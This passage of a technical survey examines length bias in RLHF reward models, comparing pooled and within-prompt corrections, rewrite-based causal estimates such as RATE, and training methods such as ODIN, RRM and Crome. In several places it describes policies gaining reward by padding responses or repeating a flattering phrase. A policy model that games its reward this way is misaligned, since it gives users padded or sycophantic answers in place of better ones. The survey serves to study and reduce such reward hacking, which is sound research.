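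The paper instead estimates the length trend separately among correct and incorrect attempts, which keeps the gap between the two groups. This requires knowing which attempts in the calibration data are correct. The correction changed the correlation between score and length from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct attempts and from −0.32 to 0.22 among incorrect ones. The opposite signs after correction suggest that the bias differed between the groups, so no single curve b(c) could remove it from both.

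### How differences between prompts enter the estimate

The independence assumption of Huang and colleagues concerns responses to the same prompt, but their LOWESS curve pools all prompts. With a straight-line fit, we can calculate how much this mismatch matters. The pooled slope is a weighted average of two others:

s_pooled = w · s_within + (1 − w) · s_between

Here s_within is the slope among responses to the same prompt, and s_between is the slope of the prompts' average scores against their average lengths. The weight w is the share of the variance in length that lies within prompts. Subtracting the pooled trend leaves a slope within prompts of

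s_within − s_pooled = (1 − w) · (s_within − s_between)

This is zero only if the two slopes are equal or all the variation in length lies within prompts. The following example has two prompts with two responses each.

| Prompt | Words | Score | After pooled correction | After centred correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 500 | 3.0 | 0.62 | 2.5 |
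| 2 | 600 | 3.1 | 0.24 | 2.5 |

Among responses to the same prompt, each extra 100 words adds 0.1 points to the score. The second prompt has longer responses and higher scores, so the slope between prompts is 0.5 points per 100 words. Only 6 percent of the variance in length lies within prompts, so the pooled slope is 0.48, close to the slope between prompts. Subtracting the pooled length effect from the scores turns a small preference for the longer response to a prompt into a much larger preference for the shorter one.

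*Centring* removes the influence of differences between prompts. It subtracts the prompt's average score from each score and the prompt's average length from each length before the line is fitted. In the example, the centred lengths are −50 and 50 words and the centred scores are −0.05 and 0.05, so the within-prompt slope is 0.1 points per 100 words. Subtracting 0.1 points for every 100 words from the original scores gives the last column. Lamparth and colleagues prove that adding any constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the centred estimate unchanged. The estimate therefore does not depend on the offsets that preference training leaves undetermined.

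A curved bias needs a different calculation, because running LOWESS on centred scores and lengths would treat an increase from 100 to 200 words like one from 2,000 to 2,100, even though the bonus for length may level off. One solution is to fit a curve to the original lengths, with a separate constant for each prompt.

Huang and colleagues came close to a within-prompt estimate when they corrected GPT-4's pairwise verdicts. They predicted the preference margin from the difference in length between two answers to the same instruction, so any constant the two answers shared cancelled out.

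Centring is needed only to estimate the bias, so the corrected scores can keep their prompt averages. Keeping them matters when a system selects responses across prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted those averages from the scores, 23 to 50 percent of the selected responses changed. The new selections had average helpfulness ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, depending on the reward model, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the responses they replaced.

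Even a centred estimate still counts as bias any quality that rises or falls with length among responses to the same prompt.

### A retest with best-of-64 selection

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether LOWESS works when a reward model is used to choose between responses to the same prompt. They generated 64 responses to each prompt with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and selected the response that each of five reward models scored highest, before and after the correction. They took the prompts from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each source, they fitted the curve on some prompts and tested it on others (512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K).

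On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length over all responses together from 0.316 to 0.037, so it succeeded by this measure. The table shows its effects within prompts and on the selected responses, with arrows running from before the correction to after it. The length-adjusted win rate compares the responses selected after the correction with those selected before, so 50 percent means no change.

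| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation within prompts | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correlation within prompts | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
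| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The correction worked as intended for the older model, which had a large bias towards length within prompts. The four newer models already had little such bias. After correction, all four had negative correlations on AlpacaEval, three of them farther from zero than before. On GSM8K, all four had positive correlations that were farther from zero than before.

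The formula for the pooled slope may explain the opposite signs. The correction leaves a negative slope within prompts if scores rise more steeply with length between prompts than within them. This may happen on AlpacaEval, where some requests call for long answers that also score well. The correction leaves a positive slope if the slope between prompts is lower than the slope within them, as it would be on GSM8K if harder problems led to longer solutions with lower scores. Lamparth and colleagues also note that a prompt's difficulty plausibly affects the average length of its responses.

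Subtracting the bias had mixed and mostly small effects on the selected responses. The AlpacaEval win rate was significantly below 50 percent for two reward models, significantly above it for two, and unchanged for one. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B but changed by at most 0.6 points for the others. The correlations within prompts predict these outcomes poorly. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the largest negative correlation on AlpacaEval and the highest win rate there.

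Lamparth and colleagues always subtracted the full curve, so they can't tell whether a smaller correction would have avoided the losses. They also warn that the adjusted win rate still responds to length, and that a change in the length of the selected responses could explain some of the differences.

For comparison, they tested a method by Fein and colleagues that finds and removes a direction in the reward model's internal activations separating long from short responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, this moved the correlation within prompts towards zero for all five reward models and gave win rates of 51.5 to 54.4 percent for four of them. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the win rate was 46.2 percent, worse than with LOWESS, although the correlation fell almost to zero.

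Fein and colleagues applied their method, which is based on responses to the same prompt, to RewardBench 2. The pooled correlation did not fall significantly for any of the four newer models, and for AllenAI-Llama-8B it rose from 0.37 to 0.44. By a pooled test, their method would therefore have failed and LOWESS would have succeeded, even though their method gave better results than LOWESS for most reward models in best-of-64 selection.

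## Can rewriting the text measure the bias without assuming independence?

Centring compares responses to the same prompt, but the longer of two responses may still be the more informative one. An experiment could avoid this problem by changing only the length of a response and scoring both versions. Any difference between the scores would come from the change in length, however length and quality are related in the data. This works without assuming mean independence, provided there is a way to change length alone.

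### The effect of length on a score

Sort responses into long and short, and imagine that each has two versions, Y(1) long and Y(0) short, that are otherwise identical. The *average treatment effect* (ATE), a term from medical trials, is the average difference between their scores:

ATE = E[r(q, Y(1)) − r(q, Y(0))]

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose a way to estimate this effect for reward models. They also consider the average effect over only the responses that are actually long (the effect on the treated, or ATT) and over only those that are actually short (the effect on the untreated, or ATU). The two can differ. For example, a reward model might add a lot for expanding a one-line answer but subtract little for trimming an essay, in which case no single length bonus would fit every response.

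What Reber and colleagues call the naive estimate is the average score of long responses minus that of short ones. It equals the ATT plus a second term:

naive difference = ATT + (average score the long responses would get if shortened − average score of the short responses)

Suppose long responses have an average reward of 1.6 and short ones 0.8. If shortening the long responses and changing nothing else would lower their average to 1.3, length accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 gap. The other 0.5 comes from other differences, such as the long responses containing more correct facts. A correction that assumes mean independence subtracts the full 0.8.

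### Overlap when the attribute is part of the text

Each existing response has only one length, so the score it would have received at another length is missing. The usual substitute is to compare long and short responses that are otherwise alike. But controlling for the whole text violates the overlap condition, because a text determines its own length.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, hold less of the text fixed. In their model, a text has a part that depends only on the attribute under study, a part that depends only on other things, such as the topic, and a part that depends on both. The first part reveals the attribute, but an analyst doesn't need it to adjust for confounding. If the analyst leaves it out, the rest of the text may be compatible with either value of the attribute, which would restore overlap.

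Nobody can mark these parts in a real text, so Gui and Veitch use predictions instead:

1. Train a language model to predict the outcome for each text twice, once as if the text had the attribute and once as if it didn't.
2. Estimate how likely a text with a given pair of predictions is to have the attribute.
3. Combine these estimates by double machine learning, with the pair of predictions serving as the measured content.

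Their proof requires that texts follow the three-part model, that overlap holds for what remains, and that readers perceive the attribute the writer intended. The last condition is easy to meet for length. But the effect they estimate is narrow, because it excludes any effect through the part of the text that depends on both the attribute and other things. If long answers to mathematics questions score higher because they have room for worked examples, that gain doesn't count as an effect of length.

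Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes and compared it with a simpler estimate that uses only the predictions. With strong confounding, high noise and a true effect of 1.0, the method's average error was 0.05, compared with 0.55 for the simpler estimate. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect 80 percent of the time, while the simpler estimate's intervals never did. In consumer complaints about financial companies, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness raised that chance by 20 points, so the unadjusted estimate had the wrong sign.

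### Causal claims from preference data

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the same reasoning to the human choices on which reward models train. The treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the response a person prefers. They give three conditions that together are enough to identify what people would choose if they saw other texts:

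- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown those texts.
- *Unconfoundedness*: the texts that a person sees are unrelated to what that person would prefer.
- *Positivity*: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of occurring.

Unconfoundedness can fail when people write their own prompts. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like such answers more than other users do. The data would then exaggerate how much people in general like jargon.

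Positivity cannot hold in practice for whole texts, because any dataset lacks almost every possible response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions about features. *Latent sufficiency* means that a limited set of features, such as correctness, tone and length, captures everything in the text that affects the preference. *Latent positivity* means that every combination of these features can occur. But complete answers usually need elaboration, so few are also succinct, and the data contain little information about how people would judge those that are.

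To measure the effect of such gaps, they built a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters. They then trained reward models on datasets in which the two features were correlated to different degrees. With no correlation in training, accuracy was 69.3 percent on new pairs with the same correlation as the training data and 64.5 percent on pairs where the correlation was negative. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy fell to 67.6 and 57.8 percent. The problem is hard to see on an ordinary test because the test pairs have the same correlation as the training data. In the full dataset they used, the actual correlation between the two features is 0.63.

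Under these assumptions, the effect of a single feature is also identifiable. It is the average preference for a response with the feature over one without it, when all their other features match. The analyst has to choose how much weight each combination of the other features gets in this average, much as in functional ANOVA.

A trained reward model is easier to study than people's preferences because its score for a text doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt, and it can score texts that no dataset contains. If a dataset has no answers that are both succinct and complete, someone can write them and score them with the model.

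### Rewriting twice

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. For a long response, it has three steps:

1. Ask a language model to make the response shorter and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to make the shortened version longer and change nothing else.
3. Subtract the score of the short rewrite from the score of the long one.

The model lengthens a short response first and then shortens it. The average difference over long originals estimates the ATT, the average over short originals estimates the ATU, and weighting the two by group size gives the ATE. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the rewriter, and rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

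The estimate doesn't use the original's own score, because language models tidy up whatever they rewrite. They correct grammar, improve formatting and make the tone slightly formal, and these changes may all affect a reward model's score. Suppose a reward model ignores length but takes off 0.3 points for typos, and the rewriter always corrects them.

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Length effect from original and first rewrite | Length effect from the two rewrites |
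|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short original with typos | 1.0 | 1.3 (long) | 1.3 (short) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Long original with typos | 1.0 | 1.3 (short) | 1.3 (long) | −0.3 | 0 |

The true effect is zero, and comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives the wrong answer for both long and short originals. The two errors cancel in the ATE if there are equal numbers of each, but not if the short originals contain most of the typos.

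Real scores show a similar gap. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from a Reddit forum, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The longer version scores 0.019 points higher on average if we compare originals with first rewrites, but only 0.002 higher if we compare the two rewrites. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but the two methods also gave very different results on the full dataset.

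### Why the errors cancel, and when they don't

Let w be 1 for a long text and 0 for a short one. Let z stand for everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and v for everything it may change by accident, such as spelling and phrasing. RATE assumes that, for a given prompt, the score is a sum:

score = g(w, z) + e(v)

Length and topic may interact, since both are inside g, but an accidental change must change the reward by the same amount whatever the length and topic. RATE also assumes that v has the same distribution after every rewrite, whether the rewrite lengthens or shortens the text and whether it is the first or the second.

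Shortening a long response gives the score g(0, z) + e(v₁), and lengthening the result gives g(1, z) + e(v₂). The difference is

g(1, z) − g(0, z) + e(v₂) − e(v₁)

Because v₁ and v₂ have the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average, leaving the effect of length on that response.

If lengthening instead introduced accidental changes worth 0.2 points on average, and shortening 0.1, the estimate would be 0.1 too high however many responses we used. *RewardExplainer* (2026) provides some evidence that direction matters. A language model rated direct rewrites on a scale from 1 to 10, and its average rating was 9.38 for adding an attribute but 7.97 for removing one. A second judge's averages were 9.44 and 8.43. The rewriting method that *RewardExplainer* proposes narrowed the gap to 0.28 points with the first judge, whose averages were 9.60 and 9.32. These ratings don't measure how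 much the flaws would change a reward, but they make equal errors in both directions less plausible.

If the effects are not additive, the estimate means something different. For example, if tidy formatting adds 0.4 points to a long text and 0.1 to a short one, the effect of length is 0.3 points larger among tidy texts than among untidy ones. RATE then measures the effect among texts in the rewriter's style, which may differ from the texts the reward model scores in use.

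Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, handle rewriting errors differently. They train a small network to recognise attributes in a reward model's internal representations, using texts that a model has lengthened or shortened. A separate term absorbs changes common to all the rewrites, so that the network doesn't mistake them for length. Like RATE, this method handles only errors that the rewrites share, so the network could still mistake an error for length if it occurs only when the model lengthens a text.

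### Tests with built-in correlations

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on IMDB film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. The classifier is accurate, so they assumed that making a review longer has almost no effect on its score. They drew 11 samples of reviews with an increasingly strong link between length and sentiment. In the first, half of the reviews of each sentiment were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short.

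The naive estimate of the length effect grew large as the link between length and sentiment became stronger, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. The result on the last sample is the most impressive because that sample has no overlap, meaning it contains no short positive or long negative reviews. No adjustment of the existing scores could separate length from sentiment there, but rewriting supplies the missing reviews.

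A similar test measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores as the experimenters sampled the data to strengthen the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The true effect was unknown, but it should not have depended on the sampling. The naive estimate rose as the correlation increased, while the RATE estimate stayed nearly constant and varied less than an estimate from single rewrites.

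The film review test shows that GPT-4o can change length without changing sentiment, but it can't show whether lengthening a text adds information, because an extra fact would not change a sentiment classifier's score.

### Is length bias an artefact of measurement?

On real reward models, the naive method and RATE often disagreed. For FsfairX, one of the two reward models that Huang and colleagues used to train language models, the naive method overstated the effect of length. Reber and colleagues suggest that earlier reports may have exaggerated this model's length bias, because long responses in the evaluation data differed from short ones in other ways. If so, subtracting the whole length trend from FsfairX's scores also removes reward for content.

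RATE still found some length effect in FsfairX. It also found that a later model designed to fix FsfairX's biases had removed this effect but had started to penalise complexity.

Later rewriting experiments found length effects of different sizes and in both directions. Fein and colleagues report statistically significant effects in all five reward models they tested. They compared original solutions with versions rewritten once, so some of the difference could come from the rewriting itself. But the same language model wrote both versions, which should keep differences in style small.

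Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting on responses to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. The longer version scored higher 60.1 percent of the time, averaged over four reward models. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence of a preference for length. They also always lengthened a response first and then shortened it, so the shorter version had been through one more rewrite than the longer one. If a second rewrite damages the text further, the longer version gets an advantage unrelated to length.

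These results suggest that naive comparisons can exaggerate length bias and, for some reward models, may account for most of the apparent bias. They don't show that length bias is an artefact in general. In Fein and colleagues' test, each wordy solution came from a concise one, so existing differences between long and short responses can't explain why the older model they tested preferred the wordy solutions.

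### Can length change while content stays fixed?

In two of the ELI5 samples, a model asked to make an answer longer and "change *nothing* else" also added content. One original answer lists the advantages of SSDs, a type of computer storage, in a few words each, and the longer version adds explanations. When the model shortened that version, the result still compared SSDs with older hard drives and mentioned compact devices, so it had more content than the original line about smaller form factors. In the other sample, the longer version added a remark about what a journey it had been to move from one website to another.

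Bharadwaj and colleagues used a nearly identical instruction. In their example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to include jogging, cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. The 30-minute recommendation is new information that could be right or wrong, though some readers would call the additions padding.

Such additions break the assumption behind the cancellation. They occur when the model lengthens a text but not when it shortens one, so comparing two rewrites doesn't remove them. RATE measures the effect of whatever GPT-4o adds when asked for a longer text. Reber and colleagues accept that the instruction partly defines the attribute, and recommend reading samples and revising the instruction until the rewrites make the intended changes.

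Other attributes have the same problem. When told to make an answer's sentiment negative, GPT-4o turned a list of what a criminal justice degree prepares students for into a list of what it does not. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the sentiment positive again. RATE counts this difference as an effect of sentiment, but a reward model should score an answer lower when it becomes false.

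Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, which allow better control because correctness can be held fixed. Clarity can still vary, since extra steps may help a pupil follow the argument. Hu and colleagues pasted the same answer three times, which adds length without information, but real responses are rarely long because they repeat a whole answer. A reward model could respond differently to pasted text, filler phrases and extra explanation, in which case length has no single effect.

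### From the effect to the unwarranted part

Even a perfect rewrite would measure only how the reward model responds to length, not how much of that response is unwarranted. To get a standard of quality, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of the same pairs. After they excluded ties and split votes, 89 of the 100 length pairs remained.

People preferred the longer version in 33.7 percent of cases, compared with 60.1 percent for the reward models. If human preferences are the standard, the reward models should favour the shorter version, so ignoring length would not be enough. But Hu and colleagues found that people preferred detailed answers to normal ones. The results probably differ because asking for detail adds more useful information than asking for length does.

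The size of an effect was a poor guide to the size of the bias. The reward models preferred versions with more list formatting 89.5 percent of the time, the largest effect that Bharadwaj and colleagues highlight, but people preferred them about as often. The instruction they print for undoing the formatting is the one for removing flattery, presumably by mistake, so this result needs some caution. For technical jargon, the reward models were close to neutral, choosing the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time. People chose it only 20.9 percent of the time, so the reward models were biased toward jargon relative to people.

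With 89 pairs, the human figure for length could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 44 percent, and the judges agreed less often about length than about any of the other four attributes. The figures are also win rates, while a correction has to subtract points from a score. Anyone using them would have to convert win rates into points and accept these judges' taste in length as the standard of quality.

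## Can training separate the two components inside the model?

The corrections and experiments described so far apply to a finished reward model. During training, developers can also use the preference labels and the network's internal representation of the text. They could build a reward model that computes quality and bias separately, then keep only the quality part.

The labels alone don't determine how the reward splits into quality and length. Suppose a network has one output for quality, r_Q, and one for length, r_L, and predicts people's choices from their sum. As with finished scores, any function of length can be added to one output and subtracted from the other without changing a prediction. Separating them requires a further restriction, and the methods differ mainly in which restriction they impose.

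### A small network for the easy part

An early approach, *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), trained two networks together on the same preferences and restricted the capacity of one of them. The main network has 7 billion parameters. The other has 560 million, uses a higher learning rate and receives text with random noise mixed in. The networks are trained on their combined output, but reinforcement learning uses only the main network. The design is based on a causal graph in which length is a confounder, linked to the text and also influencing the observed preferences.

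The design relies on the small, noisy network learning length first because length is easy to learn. But no term in the loss is specific to length, so the small network could also learn simple signs of quality, such as whether a response is on topic, and these would be removed along with length.

### ODIN's two heads

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, use measured length instead. Their reward model has two *heads*, final layers that each turn the same internal representation into a score. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

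1. The *ranking loss* is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to r_Q + r_L.
2. The *length loss* is |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L), where L is the number of tokens and ρ is the correlation across a batch of examples. Its minimum is −1, when r_Q is uncorrelated with length and r_L follows length perfectly.
3. The *orthogonality loss* is |W_Q · W_L|, where W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. It pushes the heads to read different directions in the representation.

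The length head can fit whatever length explains in the labels, so the quality head doesn't have to. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length head, because a policy trained on the sum of the two heads could still raise its reward by writing more.

Training also removes from r_Q any quality that rises steadily with length. If thorough answers are both longer and better, r_Q can't reflect that advantage without becoming correlated with length. The advantage moves to the length head and is lost when that head is discarded, much as it would be if someone subtracted a fitted line from a finished score.

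Chen and colleagues trained on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. A rank correlation between score and response length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained on the quality head did better than policies trained on an ordinary reward model that gave responses of similar length, at average lengths of 210 tokens or more. Eight students who compared responses of similar average length also preferred the ODIN policies.

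The near-zero correlation overstates how much the preference for length changed. The quality head matched people's preference on 82.4 percent of pairs where they preferred the longer response, but on only 45.4 percent of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer response in 66 percent of all pairs. These figures imply that the quality head scored the longer response higher about 73 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary reward model.

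One possible reason is that the length loss pools responses to different prompts. Preference training doesn't determine the score offsets between prompts, so the network can reduce the pooled correlation by shifting them, without changing any comparison between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 1.0 and 1.1, while those to another have 500 and 600 words and score 0.975 and 1.075. The correlation between length and score is zero, yet the longer response to each prompt still scores 0.1 higher.

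### How ODIN did in other hands

Other researchers have since trained ODIN as a baseline for their own methods, with mixed results. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used it to label preferences for DPO training. The resulting policy had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 48.3 percent, compared with 33.5 percent for an ordinary reward model. Its uncorrected win rate was lower, at 37.1 percent compared with 41.1 percent, so whether ODIN improved the policy depends on whether one accepts the length adjustment.

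*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy dropped from 62.2 to 57.9 percent when ODIN was trained on the WebGPT comparisons. The error rate fell from 64 to 39 percent on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, but rose from 19 to 45 percent where they preferred the longer one. A policy trained on the ODIN reward model won 28 percent of comparisons against a policy trained on the ordinary reward model and lost 31 percent.

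We would expect these losses if longer WebGPT answers were often better and ODIN removed the credit for length. We could also see them if annotators rewarded length for its own sake, since the labels are the only standard here. A baseline may also do poorly because of bad settings or a faulty implementation rather than the method.

### Why zero correlation is a weak restriction

Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 1 point to responses of 100 or 500 words, and no bonus to responses of 300 words. If the data contain equal numbers of each length, the correlation between length and bonus is zero, because the bonus at 100 words offsets the bonus at 500. ODIN's length loss would therefore not remove the bonus. Yet length determines the bonus completely, and a policy that writes 300 words could gain a point by adding 200 words of padding.

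Checking rank correlations, as Chen and colleagues do, would not reveal the problem, because rank correlations are also zero for a symmetrical U. Requiring either mean independence or full independence would rule out the U, because the average bonus differs between lengths.

### Penalising any dependence on length

*Beyond Reward Hacking* starts from a stronger goal, *counterfactual invariance*. Let T(z) be the prompt and response as they would have been if the characteristic had the value z. A reward is invariant if

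r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

In the causal graph, the characteristic affects some parts of the text and not others. People's labels depend on the text and also directly on the characteristic, and this direct dependence represents their bias. An invariant reward can use only the parts of the text that the characteristic does not affect.

Enforcing invariance directly would require the same response at many lengths. The paper therefore enforces statistical independence between the reward and the characteristic, which the graph implies for any invariant reward. The paper acknowledges that this condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

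The implication also depends on the graph being right. If the prompt affects both length and content, a reward that ignored length could still vary with length across the dataset, and the penalty would push the reward model away from the correct reward.

The penalty uses *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. It considers many smooth functions of the score, compares the average of each function in two groups, and takes the largest gap. With a suitable set of functions, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. The method sorts responses into bins by length and adds to the ranking loss

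λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of bins and λ sets the strength. The U-shaped bonus would incur a penalty, because scores in the 300-word bin would differ from those in the other two.

This is the *unconditional* form. If long responses are better on average, it removes their advantage, along with any difference between long and short responses in how much quality varies. The *conditional* form applies the penalty separately within the chosen responses and within the rejected ones. Suppose people choose 80 percent of long responses and 20 percent of short ones because the long ones are better, and the reward model gives 1 to every chosen response and 0 to every rejected one. Long responses average 0.8 and short ones 0.2, so the unconditional penalty is positive. The conditional penalty is zero, because all responses within each group get the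 same reward, whatever their length.

The conditional form can therefore keep quality that correlates with length, provided that the labels reflect it. But if the labels are biased towards long responses, a short response has to be unusually good to be chosen. The chosen short responses are then better on average than the chosen long ones, and the conditional penalty discourages the reward model from scoring them higher.

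Neither form did consistently better in the paper's experiments. One test added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80 percent of training pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. After reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 93 percent of test prompts. The figure was 63 percent with the unconditional form and 20 percent with the conditional form. In the prompts, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing was accurate. The test therefore measures how well the penalty suppresses a phrase, but not whether it can distinguish flattery from honest agreement.

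Another test used film reviews in which positive sentiment went together with a topic such as acting or music. The conditional form reduced the bias most, but its accuracy on reviews that mention the topic averaged 58 percent, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary reward model and 88 percent for the unconditional form. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the conditional form removed most of the bias and raised accuracy to between 97 and 99 percent. A penalty's effect on accuracy evidently depends on how the characteristic and the label are related in the data.

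*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) restricts information instead of comparing distributions. The network splits its representation into a causal factor and a non-causal one. The causal factor should be a *minimal sufficient* summary, which keeps only what is needed to predict preferences. An adversarial penalty strips the non-causal factor of anything that predicts the reward, and a reconstruction loss keeps the factors from becoming empty.

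These objectives alone do not identify length as spurious. If annotators reward length, then length helps predict their choices, so a summary sufficient for predicting those choices has to include it. This restriction preserves quality that is correlated with length, but it also preserves the bias unless a further assumption distinguishes the two.

### Pairing prompts with the wrong responses

Developers can also change the training data so that a bias no longer helps to predict the labels. Liu and colleagues draw a causal graph with two routes from a pair of responses to the preference label. One goes through a *contextual signal*, which depends on the prompt and measures how well each response answers it. The other goes through an *artifact*, which depends only on the responses and includes their length and formatting. They prove that it is not always possible to tell from ordinary preference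 data whether the second route exists. In their example, signal and artifact are perfectly correlated, so models with and without an artifact effect fit the same choices.

Their method, RRM (robust reward model), borrows responses from other prompts. For each training example, it takes the chosen and rejected responses to two other randomly selected prompts and labels new pairs by two rules:

- A response written for the prompt beats a response written for another prompt, even if people had rejected the first and chosen the second.
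- Two responses written for other prompts tie.

This gives 14 new pairs per example, eight from the first rule and six from the second. Liu and colleagues mainly keep the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong, which expands the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The chosen response is longer in about 60 percent of the original pairs, and the lengths are more balanced in the expanded data.

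Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that training on the expanded data removes the artifact's effect on the label. The proof uses the independence built into the new pairs, but the expanded data still includes the original pairs, with their original correlation. A flexible network could ignore length when a response is off topic and reward it when both responses are on topic. Ruling this out requires assuming, as in the additive equation, that the artifact has the same effect for every prompt.

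RRM has an unusual definition of quality, which is whatever depends on the prompt, so it can still reward length when a prompt calls for a long answer. But it treats good qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as clear writing and accurate facts, as artifacts, at least in the new pairs, because the second rule labels a clear off-topic response and a muddled one a tie.

On RewardBench, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Accuracy rose by 14 points in the hard chat category but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent in reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. Another possible explanation for the fall is that the ordinary model had recognised sound reasoning partly from the response alone, but they did not test this.

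A policy trained with RRM's preferences had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5 percent on AlpacaEval, and its responses averaged 1,723 characters, down from 2,416 with the ordinary reward model. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only to 51.7 percent, so most of the benefit came from training the reward model to use the prompt.

### Changing quality on purpose

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts RRM, which weakens the influence of spurious attributes, with methods that strengthen the influence of the right ones. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, Crome, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*.

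In Crome's causal graph, an answer has causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length. Length and quality may be correlated, but length makes no difference to the true reward once the question and the causal attributes are fixed. This assumption is weaker than mean independence and closer to the one behind adjusting for measured content.

The method has four steps:

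1. A language model lists the causal attributes that matter for the task.
2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version wins the resulting pair.
3. It pairs answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
4. The reward model trains on the original pairs and on those new pairs that an ordinary reward model finds difficult.

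Nobody has to name the spurious attributes in advance, which helps because there may be very many. Srivastava and colleagues accept that making an answer clearer may also make it longer. The ties are meant to offset this by placing the same two answers under an unrelated question, so that the model learns not to reward the difference in length.

The reward model keeps rewarding a quality that correlates with length if the language model lists that quality and the rewrites vary it. A quality missing from the list has no such rewrites to support it, and training on the ties may teach the reward model to ignore it. The split between quality and bias therefore depends on a language model's account of what counts as quality. Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percent, with gains of up to 13.2 percent in safety and 7.2 percent in reasoning.

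### The same response under two prompts

Cai and colleagues keep the response fixed and change the prompt. They take a response that people chose and add to its prompt a length limit that the response violates, which should lower its score. They also take a rejected response and add to its prompt a limit that the response satisfies, which should raise its score. The reward model trains on these comparisons together with the ordinary preferences.

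This method teaches the model to reward the right length when a user has asked for one, without assuming that length is irrelevant to quality. But both sides of each new comparison contain the same text, so a general bonus b(c) cancels out. The new pairs therefore do not directly train the model to reduce that bonus, and any reduction has to come from how the network generalises.

The new method seems to generalise well. Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, so that the better response was shorter in one version and longer in the other. Across six base models, ordinary reward models ranked the pairs correctly 54 to 61 percent of the time, ODIN 56 to 68 percent, and the new method 70 to 73 percent. Accuracy fell to 50 to 59 percent when the new method was trained on only one of the two kinds of new pair. With only one kind, the model may learn to raise or lower its score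 whenever the prompt contains a length limit, regardless of the response.

### Fitting a curved bias during training

ODIN can miss a bias that isn't linear in length, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* addresses this with a second network. Developers first train an ordinary reward model, without removing the bias. They then train a small network to predict that model's score from response length alone. After that, training alternates between the two networks, eight steps at a time. The reward model learns to fit preferences while staying uncorrelated with the small network's prediction, and the small network learns to predict the changed scores.

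This amounts to enforcing mean independence. Let m(t) be the average score at length t. No other function of length correlates more strongly with the score, and

Cov(r, m(c)) = Var(m(c))

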